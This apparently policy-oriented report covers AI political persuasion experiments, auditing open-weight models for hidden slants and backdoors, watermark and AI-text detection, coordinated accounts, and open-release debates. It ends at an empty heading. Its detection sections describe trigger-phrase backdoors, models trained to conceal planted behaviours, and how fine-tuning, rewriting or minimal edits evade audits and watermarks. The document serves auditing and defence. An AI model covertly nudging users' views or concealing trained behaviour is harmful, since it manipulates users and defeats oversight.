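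People can pick up a slant from a model without asking it anything. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one answer, which affected both what they wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Slanted autocomplete suggestions again moved writers' attitudes towards the assistant's position. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, few people realise that such tools are influencing them.

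Warning people in advance can reduce how far a model changes their opinions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants before a conversation that models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in opinion by about 48%. In one experiment, some participants were also told which side the model would argue, but this made no significant difference. The warnings didn't noticeably reduce people's trust in AI in general.

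This seems to conflict with Fisher and colleagues' finding that noticing a slant didn't protect people. Orchinik and Rand's evidence is stronger because they assigned warnings at random. Their participants also knew what to look for from the start, while some of Fisher and colleagues' participants may have recognised the slant only when asked about it in a survey. Hiding a model's purpose therefore probably makes it more persuasive, as long as people talk to it about politics.

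### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether such conversations happen by themselves. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People used the service for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for another eight weeks:

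- In the hidden-persuasion group, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- The control group had an ordinary chatbot.
- The open-persuasion group also had an ordinary chatbot, followed by one conversation in the final survey in which a chatbot openly argued against the person's view of basic income.

The hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation, after the conversation touched on topics like jobs, taxes or automation. Most people used the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, though they could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. Neither model had special training in persuasion.

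The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday subjects such as money and work. They paid participants for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then put an economic news story and some suggested economic questions on every participant's home page. By the end, 60% of the group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The chatbot had mentioned it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

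Hidden persuasion moved views in the intended direction by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. This equals 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved views by 0.49 points, or 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted 21% of people, compared with about 1% for hidden persuasion, which was not distinguishable from zero. The hidden effect did not appear to grow across the weekly surveys.

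People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they had sent about as many messages. A company that tried this might lose customers, but an organisation that offers a free chatbot mainly to spread its views would have less revenue to lose.

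### The effect on people who heard the argument

The figure of 0.034 is an average over the whole group, including the 40% who never saw a mention of basic income. A rough estimate of the effect on the others is:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

This assumes that the hidden instruction changed people's views only through conversations that mentioned basic income, that nobody in the control group was exposed, and that the people who answered the final survey had been exposed about as often as those who didn't.

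Velez and colleagues made a stricter calculation, counting only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the instruction's effect by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.136. This calculation needs similar assumptions, including that the instruction didn't prevent anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard.

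Both estimates are less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. If a hidden mention were as persuasive as an open conversation, reaching 60% of people would have moved the group by 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22 standard deviations. Low exposure therefore explains only part of the small effect, and the hidden mentions must also have been less persuasive than the open conversation.

### Why an open conversation did more

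Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues also ran a shorter test in which they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. Comparing this test with the main experiment helps to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the topic.

| What the chatbot did | Effect in standard deviations |
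|---|---|
| Argued openly about basic income in one conversation | 0.36 |
| Secretly favoured social media while people discussed it | 0.17 |
| Slipped in arguments about basic income, per person who heard them | 0.07 |
| Slipped in arguments about basic income, whole group | 0.03 |

The subjects and comparison groups differ, so the gap between 0.36 and 0.17 doesn't measure how much secrecy reduces the effect. But the test shows that a hidden slant can have a clear effect when people are discussing the subject. In the main experiment, someone who asked for help with a household budget would have seen a sentence or two about basic income and probably carried on with the budget. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

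Forgetting may also have reduced the effect. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening to mention basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the hidden effect was 0.099, about three times the overall figure. These people weren't a random sample, so they may have differed in other ways. The social media effect faded from 0.17 to 0.10 after three weeks and was indistinguishable from zero after nine.

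The large and small results are compatible because Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much a model persuades someone who is having a political conversation with it, while Velez and colleagues measured how much it persuades people who mostly want help with something else. Hackenburg and colleagues also warned that it was unclear whether people would sustain demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey.

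### What the experiments leave out

Both studies measured opinions on one issue at a time. A slanted model might lean in the same political direction on prisons, taxes, schools and climate policy, as models tuned on narrow material sometimes do. It would have more chances to influence users than a model that promotes a single policy. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Nobody has tested whether many small nudges in one direction would change someone's general political outlook.

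Years of use could also have a different effect than eight weeks, and the size of the difference depends on how quickly the effects fade. Suppose each month of use adds the same small effect, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives to the next month, roughly as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. The total would then level off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of one month. If part of each month's effect were permanent, the total would keep growing. Velez and colleagues planned a later survey on how long the effects lasted but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small.

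In both studies, each person talked to a single chatbot and knew it was a chatbot. A campaign can instead create hundreds of invented people who all seem to agree. Someone who would dismiss a chatbot's opinion of a car park might take forty comments from apparent neighbours more seriously.

A model can also influence which subjects people think about. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but that the assistant had already filtered which ideas they saw. Someone writing to a councillor about a new road might get good suggestions about noise and none about bus routes, and so leave buses out of the letter even though their opinion of buses hasn't changed. Both large studies surveyed people's opinions on an issue, so they would not detect this effect.

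The studies also don't show how far a personal model could change the opinions of an owner who has trusted it for years. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the hidden effect was larger among people who trusted the chatbot beforehand (0.060 against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model daily for five days. How close people felt to the model and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. This suggests that any familiar model might gain trust, but the study didn't measure political opinions.

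### The case for a small risk and the case for a large one

One reason to expect little harm is that Velez and colleagues made persuasion easier than it would normally be. They chose a subject on which people hold weak views, paid people to use the chatbot and redesigned its home page to create opportunities for persuasion. A campaign on abortion would face firmer views and have even fewer opportunities, since abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations on the service. Only about 0.7% of conversations concerned the 2026 midterm elections, even though these were a few weeks away. People who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more politically engaged than average, and their views tend to be harder to change. An organisation could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users would then be more likely to notice.

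People who expect serious harm can answer that the hidden chatbot was deliberately restrained. It used only a short instruction, while a determined organisation could add a reward model and fill its replies with one-sided facts. Small effects also matter when many people use the same model. If a shift of one percentage point were real, it would change the answers of 10,000 in every million users, which could decide a close election. Science News warned that a single biased writing assistant with many users could sway a whole population's position on a policy. Chen and colleagues add that people increasingly rely on AI for political information, including through third-party services that a malicious organisation could take over.

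The evidence supports the first group on general-purpose chatbots but leaves more room for worry about tools designed for political questions. If a local news site adds an "ask about the election" box, readers raise the subject themselves every time they use it. If the model has a hidden slant, the paid discussion of social media is a better guide to its effect than the eight weeks of use for household budgets and travel plans. The same is true of a writing assistant that helps someone draft a letter about a local tax. Such tools may have far fewer users than a popular chatbot, but those users would be reading about the disputed subject, perhaps shortly before they vote.

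## Detecting slanted models and machine-written campaigns

What people can detect depends on whether they have the model's weights, a chat window or only a few paragraphs of text. A news site that downloads a model to run an "ask about the election" box can test the model before readers use it. Readers can question the box but usually can't inspect the model behind it. Someone who finds a suspicious comment under an article has only the text.

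### Asking about both sides

One answer rarely proves a slant, because a hedged paragraph about gun control may just come from a cautious model. Auditors therefore ask the same question about a politically opposed counterpart and compare the answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Center for AI Safety, used 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The researchers asked each model to describe or argue how good, bad, right and wrong each subject is. They worded each request five ways, which gave 1,000 pairs of answers per model.

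Another AI model then graded the answers on two scores:

- **Sentiment Consistency:** The judge reads both answers in a pair together and looks for unequal treatment, using a list of 38 techniques. One technique is to write that one side "noted" something while the other side "claimed" it.
- **Helpfulness Consistency:** The judge reads each answer separately and grades it as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful.

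A model can score well on either consistency or helpfulness without being fair. One that hedges and moralises about everything treats both sides alike but is unhelpful, while one that eagerly adopts whatever view the question suggests is helpful but changes its rhetoric from one side to the other. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, had the highest Sentiment Consistency of any model without special training, but one of the lowest helpfulness scores.

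| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.6% | 24.4% |

The second score measures average helpfulness, so a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other would get 50%, the same as a model that half-helps both. An auditor should therefore also compare the averages for the two sides.

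The researchers made Qwen3-14B more even-handed by training an adapter on about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote a subtly left-leaning and a subtly right-leaning answer. Gemini then rated each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right). Answers rated 3 earned the largest reward, and the program multiplied each reward by a helpfulness score so that a useless answer earned nothing. For the other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness. On a separate test of even-handedness, Qwen's score rose from 82% to 98%.

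Anyone can apply this method to an open-weight model, but the midpoint depends on the model that writes the two reference answers. If its right-leaning answers are milder than its left-leaning ones, the midpoint will lean left. Someone could presumably train a subtle slant in the same way by moving the largest reward from 3 to 4.

The judges are also language models. When Phan and colleagues repeated the grading with four judges, the trained Qwen came first on average under all of them, though its Sentiment Consistency ranged from 45.2% to 61.5%. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each ranked itself first among the other models compared, by a small margin. Comparing the judges' scores would not reveal a slant that all four share. The subjects were American or Western, so a good score is little evidence of how a model answers questions about Taiwan or Ukraine.

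### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor counts how often a model's answers favour one side. The original model does so 50% of the time, and the auditor wants to know whether a derivative has moved to 55%. The number of answers needed from each model is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. With shares of 0.50 and 0.55, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,600 answers per model. Detecting a shift from 0.50 to 0.60 would take only about 385. The formula assumes independent answers, so asking ten questions 160 times each would mostly measure how the model answers those ten questions.

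A slant on one topic is much harder to find. If the questions cover ten topics equally and only the answers on immigration shift by five points, the overall share moves by half a point. Detecting that would take about 157,000 answers from each model. Testing each topic separately takes about 2,650 answers per topic, or 26,500 in total, with a stricter threshold to allow for running ten tests. But the auditor has to think of the right topic, and a test limited to Tiananmen Square would miss Qwen2.5's slant on Tibet.

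Someone modifying a model can also train it to change its behaviour only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, such as a local candidate's name. Bulut (2026) points out in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* that ordinary testing finds this behaviour only if a test question happens to contain the phrase.

### Hidden instructions and unstated reasons

The slant may also come from a standing instruction that the user can't see. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that detects when a chatbot's instructions change:

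1. The auditor asks the same general questions several times on two dates.
2. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each date and measures how similar the two averages are.
3. The program repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the dates and measures the similarity again.
4. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages at least as different as the real ones, the program reports a change.

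The test was right in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of instruction. It worked even when the model was instructed to let a conspiracy theory guide its answers without mentioning the theory. The test would suit a sudden change like the one to Grok in May 2025, but it would miss a slant that a chatbot had from the first day. It also flags harmless edits, since even typing errors in an instruction can shift the answers detectably. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to instructions, so the test's accuracy on fine-tuned models is unknown.

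Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor can't rely on it to reveal a bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one detail, and counted the pairs in which the decision flipped. If 100 decisions flip and 70 of them favour the same group, the imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance.

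In a test with 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. In one pair of applications, it called the same level of debt a serious concern for one applicant and acceptable for the other.

To check their method, the researchers secretly instructed another model to be biased, and the method found 85% of these biases. A language model proposes the biases to test, so the method misses any that the model doesn't propose. The main experiments didn't cover political advice, but an auditor could test it the same way, by changing only the party named in a question.

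### What the weights add

An auditor who has the weights can look for a hidden rule without guessing its trigger. Bulut trained copies of a very small Google model, Gemma 3 270M, to write computer code. When a secret phrase appeared in the prompt, some copies wrote code that contacted a different web address. A program subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights and produced a one-page list of the words that the change affected most. A language model then compared this list with a description of what the training was meant to do.

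It found the hidden rule in 40 of 47 copies and raised false alarms on 7 of 320 clean ones. But it found none of the rules in 48 LoRA adapters, the kind of modification most home users train. Comparing the original and modified models' word probabilities on six ordinary tasks worked better. With this information, the language model found 46 of the 47 rules in full copies and 41 of the 48 in adapters, without knowing the secret phrase.

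In these copies, the hidden rule made an unusual word stand out. The weight comparison never found a rule that changed only one character. A political slant built from ordinary words and small changes of emphasis would probably be hard to find too.

Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem for a large repository. Suppose a repository checks 100,000 models, one in 1,000 of which has a hidden rule, using a method as accurate as Bulut's weight comparison. It would find about 85 of the 100 bad models and wrongly flag about 2,200 good ones, so fewer than one in 25 flagged models would be bad.

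How much the weights changed in total is less informative, because all fine-tuning changes them. *SilentCall* (2026) found that the weights changed more in models with planted behaviour than in models trained the same way on only the clean part of the data. A repository will rarely have such a clean model for comparison, since a dishonest uploader has no reason to provide one.

Other programs try to reconstruct the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

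Comparing activations can also reveal the subject of narrow training, unless whoever modified the model mixed enough ordinary text into the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an AI agent given this comparison identified the general aim of the training in 91% of models. The best agent without it succeeded in 39%, even after asking the models 50 questions.

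Direct questioning is also unreliable. *AuditBench* (2026) presents a collection of models with planted behaviours. Many of the models readily disclosed these behaviours when asked, so they were trained not to. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how an auditor can make a hidden behaviour more visible by training a small number of the model's parameters a little further. This method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model they were built on.

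Comparing unrelated models may be the most useful way to find unexpected political slants. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on the same texts. They trained a program to rebuild these activations from a large set of features, some reserved for each model and the rest shared by both. One Qwen-only feature matched the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and strengthening or weakening it changed how much the model censored its answers. A Llama-only feature corresponded to American exceptionalism. They found both without first choosing a political topic to test. However, the method produces more false positives than a standard version, so someone has to check which features affect the answers.

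A user at home can ask a few dozen paired questions, which would catch only a large slant. A news site can collect several thousand answers from its own copy at little cost, and should ask the questions its readers are likely to ask, in their language. Repositories are best placed to compare an upload with its original because they usually store both. Research groups and state testing institutes can afford the methods that need specialists, but they need the provider's permission to examine the internals of a hosted model.

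### Where a model came from

These comparisons work only if the auditor knows which original model the suspect model came from. A digital signature can confirm this for an unaltered file. The developer computes a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the developer's public key to check that they have the same file. A signature from EleutherAI would have exposed PoisonGPT to anyone who checked it. But fine-tuning, merging or rounding the weights creates a new file that the original signature doesn't cover. The modifier can sign the new file, but that signature identifies the modifier without proving that the model is fair.

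Fingerprints help identify a model's origin when its label is missing or false. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) requires that a fingerprint survive in models derived from the original and not appear in independently trained ones. A program with access to the weights can compare mathematical patterns that remain after fine-tuning, as in *Who Built This Model?* (2026).

An auditor who can only chat with a suspect model can compare its decisions with those of the possible source. *Stemma* (2026) limits a model's outputs to a fixed set of choices and tests whether the suspect model draws the boundaries between them in the same places as the source. For example, two independently trained models would both call a glowing film review positive, but they might disagree about many lukewarm ones. A model derived from the source is more likely to agree with it on those.

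*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises most existing tests for having no guaranteed error rate. Some choose the most similar model from a list, even if the true parent isn't on it. Such tests may be good enough for a curious user but not to support a public accusation.

Writing style can be misleading as well. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models to name the company behind a text. The three best attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, which would explain the resemblance without any shared weights. Lineage doesn't prove a slant either, since R1 1776 descends from DeepSeek's R1 but answers most of the questions that R1 refused.

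Developers have the original weights and a commercial reason to look for unlicensed copies. A repository could test every upload against the models it already hosts and add missing labels that name the parent model. People who use a chatbot on a website can run only tests that don't need the weights, or rely on researchers to run them. A regulator with the power to demand the weights could use the stronger tests that require them.

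### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. A provider can add one while its hosted model writes, but someone running a local copy can delete that step from the software. Developers of open-weight models have therefore tried to put the pattern in the weights. *OpenStamp* (2026) does this by changing the model's last layer so that certain words become slightly more likely in certain contexts. To check a text, the developer compares the marked model with a private, unmarked version:

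score = sum over all words of log(q/p)

For each word, q is its probability under the marked model and p its probability under the unmarked one. A word for which q is 12% and p is 10% adds about 0.18 to the score, while a word that the mark makes less likely lowers it. The probability that text from the unmarked model scores τ or higher is at most e^(−τ), so a threshold of 4.6 keeps the false alarm rate on such text to at most about 1%.

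Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, tested how well this mark survives in two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. After they rounded the weights to 8 bits or removed 30% of them, they still detected the mark in 85.6% to 94.8% of texts. After brief LoRA training on ordinary web text, detection fell to 28.8% for Llama and 11.6% for Mistral. Each text was only 64 tokens long, and longer texts would provide more evidence.

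*OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a similar decline in another watermark, whose detection rate was 54.3% after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 16.9% after 1,500. The fine-tuning used a standard set of instructions and answers, so a user can erase much of a watermark without meaning to. *MarkTune* (2025) reports a watermark that is "very robust" to attacks on open weights, so watermarks may become more durable.

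A propagandist could avoid even a permanent watermark by using one of the many unmarked models already downloaded or by having a second model rewrite the text. Laws requiring labels would not change this. Checking for OpenStamp's watermark also requires the private version of the model, so a newspaper or platform would have to send the text to the developer. A state could ask developers to offer this check, but it would mainly catch people who hadn't tried to avoid detection.

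### Recognising machine-written text

Detectors that need no watermark have become much more accurate. Desai and colleagues compared leading AI models with Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the researchers. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97% of texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. In 2024, GPT-4o averaged 55% accuracy on a smaller sample.

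False alarms may be more common on new material. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram classified as human-written, though AI may have written some of them. If a platform checked a million human-written texts, it would wrongly flag 100 at an error rate of 0.01% and 5,000 at 0.5%.

The documents averaged 751 words, far more than a typical comment. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of information operations on the messaging service Telegram, warns that text detectors have limited reliability on short social media posts in several languages. Forty machine-written comments about a car park may therefore be harder to detect than one machine-written article of the same total length.

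Proving that AI wrote a text doesn't prove covert influence, because people also use AI to polish their own arguments. The best models recognised such mixed texts only about 80% of the time. Text is also hard to trace to open-weight models. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35.1% of those from eight other developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba.

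Almost anyone can now use a good detector. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol checks 1,000 documents for about $27. Qwen3.8 27B, which can run on a good home graphics card, caught 89.5% of fully AI-written texts in the smaller sample and correctly identified 99.6% of human-written ones. Newspapers can use such detectors to screen letters, and platforms can use them to screen longer posts. Fable 5.2 also identified the usernames behind 31% of recent Reddit comments from the text alone, a related ability that governments could misuse to unmask anonymous critics.

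### Finding coordinated accounts

Platforms can also look for accounts that act together. A program compares what the accounts in each pair share and when, links the pairs that are unusually similar and searches the resulting network for clusters. If two accounts each shared ten articles a week, chosen at random from the same 1,000, they would have 0.1 articles in common on average, so eight in common would be very suspicious.

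But real people don't choose articles at random. Fans of a football club or members of a union may all post the same link within minutes. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that memes and viral trends produce similar patterns without deliberate strategy. A cluster is therefore a reason to investigate, for instance by checking whether the accounts share a phone number.

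Identical text posted from many accounts is a less useful clue to a campaign now that a language model can write a different version for each account or translate the text into another language. *TeleTwin* cites an experiment in which bot detectors trained on older data became less accurate against simulated accounts run by language models. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) describes coordinated accounts that adapt in other ways, by varying the time between posts and imitating the language of genuine communities.

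Newer detectors combine several signals. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems that look for accounts with both synchronised posts and similar machine-written phrasing. Ding, Han and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media*, instead test whether one account's activity seems to drive another's. They report an F1 score of 87.3%, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are really coordinated) and recall (the share of coordinated cases that the program finds):

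F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall are equal, both are 87.3%, and about one in eight flagged cases is a mistake. Precision would probably be lower on a platform where coordinated accounts are rarer than in the test data.

Platforms are best placed to detect these campaigns because they can see login times, internet addresses and deleted posts. Outside researchers mostly have public posts, though they can sometimes trace websites through shared servers, as they did with CopyCop. States can demand account records or use intelligence about who paid for a campaign. An ordinary reader who sees forty comments from apparent neighbours has almost none of this information and can do little more than report them to whoever runs the page.

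## Whether the risk to public opinion justifies limits on release

Auditors and platforms catch some slanted models and propaganda campaigns, but usually after the weights are public and people have copied them. A developer could act earlier by delaying a release, restricting who can download the model or keeping the weights private. Each of these limits would also affect someone who wants to run a model privately for family advice. Whether limits are justified despite this depends on how much harm a release adds to what propagandists can already do.

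### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this added harm the marginal risk. They ask anyone who warns about a misuse of open weights to work through six points:

1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences and how well they work.
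4. Give evidence of the added risk, compared with hosted models or older tools.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The added risk from open release depends on the harm. Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for programs that search code for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Anyone could tune an open image model on photographs of one victim and run it on a laptop, where no company could refuse the request.

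They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six points and found six of the studies incomplete. For disinformation they chose Musser's cost analysis, which they said identified the threat clearly but did not examine how well existing defences work or whether the cheaper propaganda is effective. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and hosted models.

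### Applying the test to covert influence

Open weights create two threats to public opinion. An organisation like CopyCop can run a model on its own servers to write propaganda, and someone can publish a model with a hidden slant and wait for honest developers to build on it.

Neither threat began with open weights. The CopyCop network used the hosted GPT-3 before it moved to local models, and operators in several countries have run influence campaigns with Claude and ChatGPT. A company can also hide a slant in a hosted chatbot's instructions or fine-tune the model to have one, as Graham and colleagues did with GPT-4.1.

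Open weights remove the provider's ability to read prompts and close accounts. This defence was never very strong, because banned operators can open new accounts. Other defences, such as tracing shared servers and coordinated accounts, don't depend on the model.

Open weights, then, mainly help a campaign avoid bans and refusals. These are real advantages, but most of the operators that Anthropic and OpenAI caught had managed without them. The added risk from slanted models is harder to dismiss, because a provider can correct a hosted model centrally, but nobody can correct all the copies and derivatives of published weights. However, most of the slants that researchers have found in derivatives seem to be inherited from the original models, and the best-known deliberate case, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration.

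A slanted model is easier to defend against in one respect, because anyone with the weights can test it before using it. People can also partly defend themselves against a persuasive chatbot. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, warning people beforehand roughly halved its effect.

On present evidence, the added risk from self-hosted campaigns looks small, while that from slanted derivatives is less certain and may be larger. This assessment assumes that finding an audience will stay expensive, and its largest uncertainty is how much private use goes unseen. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their test alone can't settle a release decision. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing a model, and it covers only the kinds of misuse that people have already thought of.

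### Release can't be undone

The case for caution is that a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, even if someone discovers a much more effective method of persuasion a year later. Keeping the model hosted for another six months leaves the developer free to publish it afterwards. Once the weights are public, no one can monitor all of the model's use, as the developer could while hosting it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that what a developer does before release is therefore more important.

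In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei made the general argument that open-weight models are very difficult to equip with guardrails, that their use is hard to monitor and that nobody can withdraw them. He opposes a ban and calls instead for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* similarly argues that publishing the weights is a separate business decision that shouldn't excuse a company from reducing foreseeable risks.

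Persuasion isn't on Amodei's list of tests. Amodei does fear that authoritarian governments will use powerful AI to repress their people, but says that whether the models have open weights is irrelevant to that danger. Anyone who wants to limit releases to protect public opinion therefore has to extend an argument that its best-known advocate makes about other harms. The argument is weaker when applied to public opinion, because a single successful misuse in biology could be catastrophic, whereas propaganda has to work on many people. That usually leaves time to expose and answer it, though an election can take place first.

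### A few companies steering everyone

Supporters of open release worry more about the risks of restricting it. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) by 3 August 2026. The signatories concede that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but argue that relying on closed models "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers", whose failures outsiders may be unable to detect.

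Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they help prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety".

For public opinion, the strongest version of this argument is that a hosted provider can change what every user reads overnight, as the edit to Grok's instructions did in May 2025. One hidden instruction can't steer a million people who run differently tuned models on their own machines. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable, while open weights let others decide differently.

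Some people also need privacy from the provider. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident planning a protest with an AI model. If the model is hosted, the company can read the plan, a government can demand it and a spy can steal it. Hosted models also generally require a bank card, which excludes many people under authoritarian governments. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone aren't yet powerful enough to run the assistants activists need.

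Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang led the open letter, sells the chips that run open-weight models. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that it was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Google and OpenAI signed, although they also depend on selling hosted models.

Open weights also don't guarantee that power spreads. Qwen is the base for so many derivative models that one company's slant can reach many products that look independent. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it accessible. Free weights are of little use to someone who owns only a phone if the model needs a server to run.

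### Distribution as the bottleneck

A third view is that access to models matters little because propagandists already have plenty of text but lack readers. Kapoor and colleagues take this view in their assessment of Musser's study, arguing that the expense of maintaining accounts and avoiding moderators "is likely to overshadow the cost of content creation".

A short calculation shows why this matters:

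total saving = w · s

Musser's upper estimate is that AI removes about 70% of the cost of writing. At that rate, a campaign that spends 20% of its budget on writing saves 14% of the budget, and one that spends 80% saves 56%. A hosted model offers much of the same saving, so the marginal risk of releasing open weights comes only from the part that a ban or refusal on the hosted model would have taken away.

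The known campaigns fit this view fairly well. Restricting the release of weights would have made little difference to the French advertising agency, which lacked readers, or to the Russian radio campaign, which already had a station to broadcast its scripts.

But AI can also do some of the distribution. The Turkish company that targeted Malaysian voters used Claude to build software for managing its fake accounts. If agents learn to run such accounts cheaply and convincingly, distribution will be less of a bottleneck. The argument is weaker still for slanted models, because honest developers distribute them free of charge. Someone who plants a slant in a popular model doesn't have to find readers for a news site's "ask about the election" box, because the site already has them.

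### Where the disagreement lies

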